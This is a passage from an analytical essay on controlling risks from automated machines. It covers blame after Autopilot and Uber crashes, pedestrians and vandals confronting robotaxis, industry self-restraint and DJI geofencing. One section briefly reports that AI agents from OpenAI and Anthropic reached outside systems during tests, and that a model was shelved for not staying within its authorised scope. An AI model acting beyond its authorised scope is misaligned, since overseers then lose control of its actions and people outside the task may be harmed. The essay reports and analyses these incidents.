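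One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. But the design made the mistake harder to correct. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again when a pilot lowered the nose. Two pilots were moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. Airbus had started to replace the sensors on this model but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

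Aviation rules encourage blaming the pilot for accidents involving automation. American regulations have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft since long before computers did most of the flying. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and a bad handover still causes an accident, officially only the pilot has failed.

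Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of investigation. The technicians could not have known they had given an overdose, because the machine displayed an error indicating that it had not delivered the dose. Crumple zones seem more likely when an accident is sudden and public and someone appears to have been able to stop it. We cannot tell from a few chosen cases how often this happens, and Elish was studying public perceptions of blame rather than court judgments.

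Within days of Elaine Herzberg's death, the police chief of Tempe, Arizona, suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

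The driver only partly fits the idea of a crumple zone, because she had more control than the Air France pilots and could have watched the road instead of her phone. But prosecuting her could do little about the company's decisions to disable the Volvo's emergency braking and leave one person alone in the car. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. Although the driver took the criminal blame, Uber bore at least part of the cost, so it still had a financial reason to make its cars safer.

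A fully driverless car has no operator to blame for a crash, but other drivers can still be blamed. Elish suggests that people who run into the back of cautious self-driving cars may also be crumple zones, taking the blame for crashes that the car's unexpected driving may have helped cause. Nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars are rear-end collisions. If courts and insurers always blame the driver behind, Waymo has little financial reason to make its cars' braking easier to anticipate.

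### The Autopilot verdict

Juries can also divide the blame. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, driver-assistance software that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle at 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

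In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. It awarded $200 million on top of $42.6 million in compensation, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. In November it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash, as Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The victims' side replies that Tesla misled the driver about how safe Autopilot was, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

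Software that drives well most of the time makes drivers more likely to stop paying attention. The manufacturer can reduce this inattention, for example by monitoring where drivers look, and has a reason to do so if it must pay for part of the resulting harm. Tesla argues that car makers do not insure the world against reckless drivers, which is right about recklessness that has nothing to do with the car.

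The case also shows how much a lawsuit can depend on records the company holds. Tesla said it could not recover the Autopilot data from the car, but the victims' lawyers obtained it with the help of a hacker. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash* reports that the data showed the car had detected the hazard seconds before impact but had not triggered emergency braking.

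Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to overturn the $243 million verdict against Tesla, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They think such large awards deter useful innovation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that liability instead encourages companies to make safer products, as Curley reported in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

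Shavell's remedy for missing lawsuits can be used to judge the amount. Tesla's total is 5.7 times the compensation, which would be about right if the company paid for roughly one in six of the harms it was responsible for. The proposed limit would make the total four times the compensation, which would be about right if Tesla paid for one in four. Nobody knows the real proportion, and the jury was not asked to estimate it.

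Jalopnik reports that Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits after the verdict. One later settlement, over a Tesla that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, was confidential, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A confidential payment can still push a company to fix its product, but it keeps other manufacturers and regulators from learning what the trial evidence would have shown.

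## Informal social control

Informal social control is pressure that has no legal force. Customers can stop buying from a company, engineers can refuse to work on its machines, and neighbours can complain or stand in the way. The company may also face disapproval and lose standing. This pressure can affect a company even if it settles its lawsuits in private, because the people applying it don't need to go to court. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list self-regulation as a form of social control, but they do not explain what would make an industry regulate itself.

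### Five sources of control

The American legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied informal pressure in *Order without Law* (1991), a book about cattle ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California. When cattle strayed onto someone's land, the neighbours rarely went to court, and many misunderstood the law. They kept a rough mental account of favours and damage. If a rancher repeatedly let his animals stray, they gossiped about him, and as a last resort they threatened to harm the animals.

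Ellickson distinguished five sources of control according to who makes the rules and who punishes a breach. The table illustrates them with a company that delivers parcels by drone.

| Source of control | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Personal ethics | An engineer will not approve an update she thinks is unsafe |
| The other party | Agreements | A shop stops using the drones after one drops a parcel |
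| Social forces | Norms | Neighbours publicly criticise flights over a school |
| Organisations | Internal rules | A trade association expels the company |
| The state | Law | A regulator grounds the fleet |

The first four can work without legal force. Ellickson expected norms to work best in a close-knit group, where people deal with each other repeatedly, news spreads and everyone has some power over the others. A rancher whose cattle strayed this year might need his neighbours' help next year. A pedestrian may never meet the same robotaxi again, and the company's managers may live in another city, so the methods used in Shasta County may not work on robotaxi companies.

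The rancher also cared what his neighbours thought of him, which a drone cannot do. A sanction can change a machine's behaviour only through its enablers. This requires that people can see what the machine does and identify a person or company behind it, and that this person or company cares about the sanction. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance does so in public with the company's name on its doors, but someone whose files are copied by an AI agent may see nothing and have nobody to complain to.

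Informal social control does not always work, even when the company is known and its conduct is visible. In 2023, San Francisco's emergency services complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a state commission then let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services despite the complaints.

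### Playing chicken with a cautious car

People on the street can also put pressure on a machine by getting in its way. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed this as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, a pedestrian and a driver both want to go first, but a collision would be worse for either of them than waiting. Pedestrians usually wait, even when they have the right of way, because they have more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. When Millard-Ball replaced the human driver in the game with an automated car that obeys the law and avoids risk, the pedestrian went first.

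A little arithmetic shows why. Let p be the probability that the car fails to stop, t the number of seconds the pedestrian saves by not waiting, and H the harm of being hit, measured as the number of seconds she would give up to avoid it. She gains by stepping out if

pH < t

A pedestrian has less reason to wait for a car when it is more likely to stop for her. Suppose H is 10 million seconds, or about four months, and waiting would take her 10 seconds. If human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times, stepping out has an expected loss of 1,000 seconds, so she waits. If automated cars fail once in 100 million times, the expected loss is a tenth of a second, so she steps out.

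This assumes she knows which kind of car is coming, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. If she cannot tell, waiting remains her better choice until just over 99 per cent of cars are automated, because the few remaining human drivers account for nearly all the danger. But robotaxis with roof sensors are easy to recognise, and the cyan lamps NHTSA has proposed would identify other automated cars.

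Millard-Ball also assumes that the car has room to brake. At 25 mph it will hit someone who steps out 5 metres ahead, however cautious its software is. People who are used to robotaxis stopping for them could misjudge the distance, or step out in front of a human driver too.

If pedestrians did behave this way, automated cars would be slow in city centres, and some people would walk or cycle instead. That could make the streets safer without new rules. But Millard-Ball notes that cities might also respond by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and punishing jaywalkers. These measures would keep the cars moving by restricting pedestrians, who are the people at risk.

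In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a version of the game with a real vehicle. They wanted to solve the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that stops for everyone makes no progress. In their model, the pedestrian and the vehicle approach the same point and repeatedly choose to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to yield, because a car that always yields gives the other side no reason to do so.

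Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a small one-passenger vehicle. For safety, the vehicle travelled at no more than 0.2 metres a second, so the volunteers had to take tiny steps to slow down in proportion. The pedestrian won 57 per cent of the contested moments. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary traffic, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushed the results towards an even split.

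The more informative result is that the volunteers seemed to have little fear of a collision. Their behaviour fitted the model best if they considered a collision only as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions for people in real traffic. The volunteers knew that the vehicle was slow and that the person inside could stop it. He made three emergency stops, and each time the volunteer admitted to having tested him on purpose and said that they would have been less aggressive without him. This is weak evidence for Millard-Ball's prediction, since the setting was so artificial, but it does suggest that people push harder when they think someone or something will keep them safe.

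Soni and Fox's remedy is a car that has a very small chance of not yielding. They suggest that it would not have to hit anyone, because coming uncomfortably close may be enough of a threat. A regulator who allowed this would accept a car that frightens people on purpose, and someone who stumbled into the road would face a risk that the car's designers had chosen. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes another way for machines to sanction people, in an online game about a one-lane bridge where a virtual car can punish a human player who crosses out of turn.

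### How people treat robots in public

Observations of real streets suggest that people rarely test automated vehicles deliberately. Researchers watched more than 22 hours of video from automated shuttles in Trikala in Greece and La Rochelle in France, and classified 516 encounters with other road users. People crossed in front of the shuttle in 186 encounters and stopped to let it pass in 37. A pedestrian or cyclist tested the shuttle in only five, for example by stepping into its path to see what it would do. Some of the people who crossed may have done so because they trusted the shuttle to stop, but researchers cannot tell this from video.

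Children in one shopping mall repeatedly blocked a robot's way, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Researchers interviewed 23 of these children, aged five to nine, and found that most had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it.

Some adults also mistreat robots. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports an experiment in which several university-age adults, unaware that they were in an experiment, stole from a robot or handled it aggressively. None of them treated a human in the same role that way. When the robot asked them to stop, some did, but others laughed and carried on, sometimes until the experimenter stepped in. People evidently give less weight to disapproval from a machine than from a person.

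Other passers-by help robots. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) describes a street robot that showed when it was uncertain what to do. In 15.5 hours, 29 people helped it. About 13,000 people walked past, based on the study's counts of foot traffic, so roughly one in 450 helped. Companies should not rely on strangers to free robots that get stuck.

Hardly any of this is social control. A child who kicks a robot to see what happens is not objecting to a risk, and the manufacturer learns nothing from the kick about making the robot safer.

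### Attacks on robotaxis

Attacks on robotaxis are more plausible as a form of protest. *REVIVE* (2026), a paper on how cars might detect vandalism, cites news reports that a crowd destroyed a Waymo car in San Francisco in February 2024 and that a group sprayed graffiti on another that September with passengers inside. Fortune (2025) reported that people damaged at least six Waymo cars in Los Angeles in June 2025 and burned some of them completely. Obstruction can also be a joke. A prankster in San Francisco got 50 Waymos ordered to the same street, according to Fortune (2026).

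Some people in San Francisco have a complaint about risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the city's fire department were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. Residents could reasonably ask why companies chose to test there. But the Los Angeles attacks took place during protests against federal immigration raids. A company can hardly tell from a burned car whether the attack was about the machine, let alone which of the machine's behaviors to change.

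Destroying a few autonomous cars has very little direct effect on crashes. At the crash rates Teoh and colleagues found, there would be about 0.05 extra crashes if human drivers took over all the trips of six destroyed cars for a month. A burning car is a much greater danger to people in or near it.

A car's caution can also endanger its passengers during an attack. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026) describes passengers who were stuck because the car would not drive away. The OECD marks this summary as AI-generated, so its details need checking, but the problem follows from the design. A car that never pushes through a crowd protects the crowd, but it also allows anyone who stands in front of it to trap the passengers. The car would have to distinguish an attack from a street party to handle both well. Such obstruction therefore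 increases the control that the car needs, which widens the control gap.

Companies have responded by protecting their cars. In *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism* (O'Kane, 2025), Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-CEO, said that the company was working with the police to pursue the vandals. UCLA IoES's *Rajit Gadh for the The San Francisco Standard* mentions no-go zones and suggests that companies might also add sensors for heat and smells. A no-go zone lowers the control the cars need, as a permit that excludes certain streets would. But it keeps the cars away from places where people attack them, which are not necessarily where the cars are most dangerous, so a quiet street with a badly mapped school crossing would stay open.

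### What Tesla drivers taught one another

Users can also influence how people use a machine by telling one another what it can do. Stilgoe examined this in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* after the death of Joshua Brown, a Tesla enthusiast. In May 2016 Brown's Model S hit a white truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on, and neither it nor Brown braked. He had used it for 37 and a half minutes of the journey and touched the wheel only eight times, in response to warnings. The NTSB calculated that he would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck.

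Tesla told its customers that they remained responsible for driving, but on YouTube they could watch other owners drive with no hands on the wheel. In one popular video, the driver appears to be asleep. Some owners claimed to have found ways to silence the warnings. Like the oil workers who took hoops off a ladder, these owners were removing a barrier that got in their way, but they could also show thousands of strangers how to do it.

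Drivers could have used the same websites to warn one another. Some of the failures they recorded were instructive, such as a moth blocking a car's radar. But a video of a smooth drive shows only that Autopilot worked on that occasion, and people are probably more eager to post smooth drives than embarrassing mistakes. An owner who watches many videos of smooth drives may become more confident without learning where the system fails. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Autopilot accidents were far more likely among expert users.

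Stilgoe mainly criticises Tesla, which he accuses of privatising what could have been learned. Its cars sent the company data from millions of miles of driving, and an improvement learned from one car could reach them all, but outsiders did not have this data. The public heard about Brown's crash only about six weeks later, when Tesla published a blog post. When the magazine Consumer Reports called for a moratorium on Autopilot, Tesla replied that it based its decisions on real-world data, not media speculation.

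Disapproval also came from the car industry and government. An engineer at Volvo called Autopilot an "unsupervised wannabe", and Germany's transport minister asked Tesla to change the name. Tesla kept the name, citing a survey in which 98 per cent of German drivers knew the system's limits. But it changed the software to require more frequent contact with the wheel and to lock inattentive drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip. Federal investigations were under way at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the criticism contributed to these changes. The NTSB still thought that touching the wheel was a poor measure of attention and that Tesla had done little to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

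Musk also put pressure on critics by telling journalists that they were "killing people" if their negative articles dissuaded people from using autonomous vehicles. His argument depended on Autopilot being safer than human driving, which few people outside Tesla could check.

### Codes, ratings and refusals

Engineers are better placed than passers-by to notice a control gap before it hurts anyone. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, requires its members to report signs of danger in a system under its code of ethics. Under the same code, they may have to blow the whistle if their managers do nothing. But the association can only expel members who ignore the code, and nobody needs to be a member to write software for a car. A doctor who is struck off can no longer practise, but only because the law backs up the profession's decision.

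In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics affects decisions. They presented 63 students and 105 professional developers with ethical dilemmas from software work. Participants asked to consider the code answered no differently from the others. A code may still help an engineer who has already decided to object, because she can point out that her profession requires her to object.

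The effect of an objection depends on who receives it. According to a 2018 report in The Information, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving division, emailed executives five days before the crash in Tempe to warn that the test cars were routinely being damaged in accidents. The executives could see the problem and had the power to fix it, but ignoring an internal email had no immediate consequences for them. If Miller had gone to the press, the consequences for them might have been serious, though he would also have risked his career.

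Employees can make their objections harder to ignore by refusing to work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an American military programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees succeeded partly because they were hard to replace. Contractors who label images or supervise robotaxis remotely probably have less power, although they may see more of the failures.

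Certification can make safety visible to customers, who could not otherwise judge it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of an online casino that a security company certifies as safe from hackers. However, the applicant often pays the certifier and can go to a more lenient one, which weakens such schemes.

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing programme backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, largely avoids this because it publishes its ratings whether or not the manufacturer likes them. After its first results in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did so within months. The programme met all the conditions for informal control, since anybody could read the ratings, the manufacturers were named, and a bad rating could reduce sales. A rating for driverless cars might work in the same way if it were based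 on tests of how they drive. But the threat of lost sales protects customers better than it protects other road users. Someone choosing a robotaxi may care more about the price than about how it drives around cyclists, and cyclists who aren't customers can't take their business elsewhere.

### The promises of 2026

Developers of AI systems have made many promises about their own conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on risk. These publications make its conduct more visible, but the revised policy gives the company more freedom to continue development.

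Pressure grew again that summer after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during tests. A staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for international cooperation. The similar titles suggest that staff opinion had some influence, though the incidents alone would have been enough reason to write the essay.

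Anthropic committed only to the first of Amodei's three steps, which it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. A promise to admit evaluators is easier to check than a promise to be careful, because evaluators are either present or not. How much they can achieve depends on what they are allowed to examine and whether they can publish without permission. OpenAI, for example, had asked the outside investigators of the July attack to examine only one week of it.

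On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If a company appoints a weak auditor, the only sanctions are embarrassment and the displeasure of the other signatories and the White House.

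The clearest changes in conduct came before the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training during the summer. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October because, according to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they are better evidence of restraint than signing the accord. But they followed embarrassing failures, and regulators and senators were already asking questions. Informal pressure may have worked mainly because the companies expected formal pressure to follow.

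### Whether restraint survives competition

The usual objection to voluntary restraint is that a company that holds back loses business to one that doesn't. Anthropic's revised policy supports this objection, since its condition for pausing now refers to competitors. So does Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its promise about weapons after almost seven years. Two Google executives wrote at the time about a global competition for leadership in AI.

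Competition does not always have this effect. Suppose two developers promise to hold back a risky product for eight quarters. Each earns $3 billion a quarter while both keep the promise. If one secretly breaks it, that developer earns $5 billion a quarter until the other finds out. Both then sell the product and undercut each other, so each earns only $1 billion a quarter.

| When the other company finds out | Total for the company that breaks the promise |
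|---|---|
| Never, because it keeps the promise | $24 billion |
| After 2 quarters | $16 billion |
| After 4 quarters | $24 billion |
| After 6 quarters | $32 billion |

Breaking the promise pays only if the breach stays secret for more than a year. Evaluators inside the companies could therefore support restraint even without the power to stop anything, because each company would learn sooner what the other was doing. However, the example favours restraint because it has only two companies, and both made the promise. A third company that made no promise could release the product on the first day, and evaluators at the other two would make no difference.

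Some companies release autonomous technology cautiously even when a rival does not. While Tesla was letting customers try out Autopilot, Cadillac delayed a similar system, Super Cruise. Stilgoe quotes a spokesman saying that the company would not "beta test" with customers. When Super Cruise went on sale in 2017, it worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check whether the driver was watching the road. Mercedes limited its system so that drivers would not mistake it for a self-driving car. Established manufacturers have reputations to protect, and they can advertise caution as a feature.

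Whole industries have kept promises too. In 2016, 20 car makers that together held nearly all of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard by September 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2023 that all 20 had done so. The promise was easy to keep. The technology was cheap by then, anyone could check whether a car had it, and no major competitor had stayed out. But when NHTSA adopted a rule in 2024 that required much better performance, including at night and with pedestrians, the industry's trade association challenged it in court.

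Scientists have also agreed to pause research they wanted to do. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions the following year. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants. The field was small, the pause was short, and most laboratories depended on public money. AI companies are competing for far larger rewards, mostly with private money, so Asilomar is only limited evidence that they could do the same.

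A law can also require a voluntary practice without requiring its most demanding part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 began to require them in January 2026. Developers must follow their frameworks, but the law largely lets them decide what to promise. In February 2026, Anthropic was therefore able to withdraw its pledge to pause, provided that it published the change and its reasons.

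## How the methods compare and combine

The methods of reducing risk often depend on one another, so it helps to know what each can do that the others can't. SB 53, for example, depends on safety frameworks that companies write themselves.

### Six differences

| | Safety engineering | Regulation | Liability | Informal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Just before or during an accident | Before use, and after reports of trouble | After harm, though companies may anticipate it | Usually after people notice something |
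| What people must know | How harm reaches its victims | What to require, and who is complying | Who caused this harm, and how to prove it | What the machine did, and whose it is |
| Unforeseen hazards | Covered if the barrier works whatever the cause | Covered by broad limits, rarely by specific rules | Covered for compensation more than prevention | Covered if they are visible |
| How people evade it | Removing or disabling barriers | Hiding facts, breaking rules or moving away | Withholding evidence or having few assets | Staying anonymous or waiting for attention to fade |
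| How fast it adapts | Weeks for software, years for hardware | Days for an order, years for a standard | Years | Hours for a complaint, years for a norm |
| Who pays | Manufacturers, then customers | Companies, taxpayers and users who lose a service | Companies and insurers, or victims whose claims fail | The people who complain or refuse |

A barrier can act within a fraction of a second because engineers installed it in advance. Regulators can also act early, by refusing a permit, but they learn about many dangers only from incident reports. Courts act after somebody has suffered harm, although the prospect of paying damages may have made the company more careful beforehand. People usually apply informal pressure in response to something they have seen, but an engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe update acts before the public is at risk.

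Engineers need to know how a harm would reach someone, but not necessarily what would start it. A regulator needs similar knowledge to write a good rule, and must also check whether companies follow it. A court has to understand only one accident, but the victim may need records that the company holds. Bystanders need the least expertise, but they must be able to see what happened and tell whose machine it was.

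This affects how well each method copes with surprises. A ban on flying drones over crowds, like a parachute, protects people whatever makes the drone fall, whereas a rule about lidar in rain protects them only from that fault. A court can award damages for an accident that nobody predicted, but a company cannot take specific precautions against a danger it has not imagined, so liability is better at compensating people for such accidents than at preventing them. Informal control can respond to any surprise that people can see, such as a robotaxi driving into a fire scene.

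People evade each method differently. They can disable safety devices, as when Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and oil workers took apart a ladder guard. A company can evade regulation by moving. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars in December 2016, Uber took them to Arizona. A company can expect to pay less in damages if it has few assets or keeps records from victims. Informal pressure weakens when reporters turn to other stories, and people can't put pressure on an owner they can't identify.

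The methods work at different speeds. Waymo updated its whole fleet in two weeks, but a new sensor can take years to develop and install. California closed the freeways to Waymo within days of a new incident, whereas the American brake standard still required a pedal three decades after its adoption. Liability is the slowest method; the Autopilot verdict came more than six years after the crash. A complaint can spread within hours, but a whole industry may take years to treat the behaviour as unacceptable.

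The manufacturer pays for a barrier at first but usually recovers the money through its prices. Under regulation, companies do the compliance work, taxpayers pay the inspectors, and passengers may lose trips they wanted. The company or its insurer pays damages, but if the claim fails, the victim bears the loss. Informal control looks free to companies and governments because other people do the work and take the risks. School staff in Austin did their own jobs and also counted the buses that Waymo's cars had passed, and an employee who speaks out may lose her job.

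### Engineering before human behaviour

Safety law in many countries ranks some of these methods. Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) explain in *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of a national plan for Australian robotics, that the law requires companies to minimise risk by engineering before they rely on human behaviour. Workplace regulators use a longer version of the same ranking. An employer should first try to remove the hazard, then to replace it with something less dangerous, then to put a barrier around it. Rules and training come after these, and protective clothing comes last. Australian law requires each step "so far as is reasonably practicable".

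The main reason for this order is that people have to follow a rule every time, including when they are tired or in a hurry. Suppose a warehouse worker has a reason to enter a robot's aisle 1,000 times a year. If a rule forbids entry and she obeys it 99 per cent of the time, she will walk in front of a moving robot 10 times a year. If a gate cuts the robot's power and fails once in 10,000 openings, she will walk in front of a moving robot once in ten years. The gate also protects a visitor who has never heard of the rule.

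Some of the best evidence comes from farming. Sweden began requiring protective frames on new tractors in 1959. The researcher Bengt Springfeldt found that deaths from overturning tractors fell from about 17 to 0.3 per 100,000 tractors between the late 1950s and 1990. The frames probably explain much of the fall, because they protect drivers when tractors overturn, although other things also changed on Swedish farms over those decades. By contrast, a 2008 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found no evidence that education alone reduced injuries among farm workers. The Swedish case supports regulation as well as engineering, because farmers bought tractors with frames after the law required them.

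The principle is harder to apply when a machine's hazards are unknown at the design stage, because engineers cannot remove a hazard they have not identified. Frequent software updates add to the difficulty. Devitt and colleagues argue that certification before sale will no longer be practical for robots whose software changes often, and suggest automated checks that continue while the robot is in use. These checks can find breaches of existing rules, but not dangers that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

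*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, helps identify the machines for which this is a serious problem. It points out that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Makers of delivery drones, for example, can follow the engineering-first principle from the start because falling objects are a known danger. The article lists technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage. AI agents fit that description because an agent that can write and run code might cause harm in very different ways.

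It is often better to limit exposure to such machines first, by using only a few of them on unimportant tasks, and to add specific barriers as the hazards become known. This reverses the usual order, in which barriers come before rules about where the machine may work. It is still consistent with the reason for the principle, because engineers can enforce the limit with software or by disconnecting a cable. The principle also works badly if companies treat human reports as a last resort, because engineers often learn of new hazards from the people who work near the machine.

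### A risk budget

A risk budget shows how much each measure contributes to bringing a machine within the acceptable level of risk. Suppose a fleet of delivery drones would cause 40 injuries per million flight hours without any safety measures, and 5 is acceptable. Parachutes and other barriers reduce the rate to 8. A restriction on flying over busy streets reduces it further to 4, if the companies operating the drones always obey it.

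If they obey for a proportion c of flight hours, the average rate is

4c + 8(1 − c) = 8 − 4c

| Measures in use | Injuries per million hours | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Open |
| Barriers | 8 | Open |
| Barriers, and a restriction that operators always obey | 4 | Closed |
| Barriers, and a restriction that operators obey 70 per cent of the time | 5.2 | Open |
| Barriers, and a restriction that operators obey 90 per cent of the time | 4.4 | Closed |

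Operators must obey the rule at least 75 per cent of the time to keep the gap closed. Suppose they obey it 70 per cent of the time. Residents then start photographing drones over busy streets and sending the pictures to the regulator. If this raises compliance to 90 per cent, it closes the gap without changing the drones or the rule.

Informal control reduces risk here only by increasing compliance with the restriction, so the rate cannot fall below 4, however many pictures the residents send. Without the restriction, they would have no breach to report and the rate would stay at 8. The barriers are also necessary. Without them, perfect compliance would only reduce the rate from 40 to 20, assuming the restriction still halved the risk.

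Better engineering could achieve the same result as the residents. If improved barriers reduced the rate to 7, and the restriction still halved it when followed, 70 per cent compliance would be enough, with an average of 4.55. This might be a good investment for a company that doubts its dispatchers will comply.

The calculation assumes that operators break the rule at random. They may be most tempted to break it at lunchtime, when orders are plentiful and the streets are busy. If the rate during those hours is 16 instead of 8, even 90 per cent compliance gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16, or 5.2, and the gap reopens. A regulator therefore needs to know when operators break a rule as well as how often.

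### Keeping drones out of restricted airspace

In 2013, DJI, a Chinese company that dominates the American drone market, began building geofences into its drones. These are virtual boundaries that the software compares with the drone's position. In the strictest zones, such as those around some airports and prisons, the software blocked flight. In others, the pilot could fly after showing permission or dismissing a warning. DJI's customers usually fly their drones themselves, but geofences can also keep autonomous drones out of an area.

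On 13 January 2025 DJI began replacing the blocked zones in the United States with warnings. A pilot who approaches an airport now gets an alert but can keep flying. In Hollnagel's terms, DJI turned a functional barrier into a symbolic one.

DJI (2025) said it introduced geofencing voluntarily, when there were few rules for drones. Governments had since published official maps and required Remote ID, a signal giving a drone's identity and location, which DJI said made enforcement much easier. The company wanted to return control to pilots, who are legally responsible for their flights, and had been making the same change in Europe since January 2024. The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* reports that DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, also mentioned the work of managing requests from authorised users. DJI denied that it was reacting to possible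 tariffs. IDGA's *DJI removes key flight restriction software in US* quotes Welsh's predecessor, Brendan Schulman, who warned of a "potentially enormous impact", especially among pilots who know less about airspace.

DJI was in effect arguing that law could now replace its barrier. A study from before the change gives some reason to doubt this. Wallace et al. recorded 258 flights by DJI drones in Tampa, Florida, over 19 days. None was in a blocked zone and two were in zones that the pilot had to unlock, but half were in zones with a strong warning. This suggests that pilots obey a block and ignore a warning. However, the researchers could not count pilots who tried to take off and failed, and few people may have wanted to fly in the blocked zones anyway. AVweb reported that an earlier study in Daytona Beach also concluded that geofences deter few pilots unless the geofences restrict the flight.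 Yet according to AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger*, the Daytona Beach study detected some drones in a zone that pilots had to unlock, and the researchers could not explain how the drones got there.

Enforcement is also harder than DJI implied. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), used Remote ID receivers to track drones near several airports. The researchers could match only 53 per cent of flights near Daytona Beach's airport, and 32 per cent near Terre Haute's in Indiana, to a permission from the FAA's automated system. Some of the other pilots may have had a different kind of permission. The receivers had a short range, most air traffic controllers lacked access to such data, and many flights were over before anyone could intervene.

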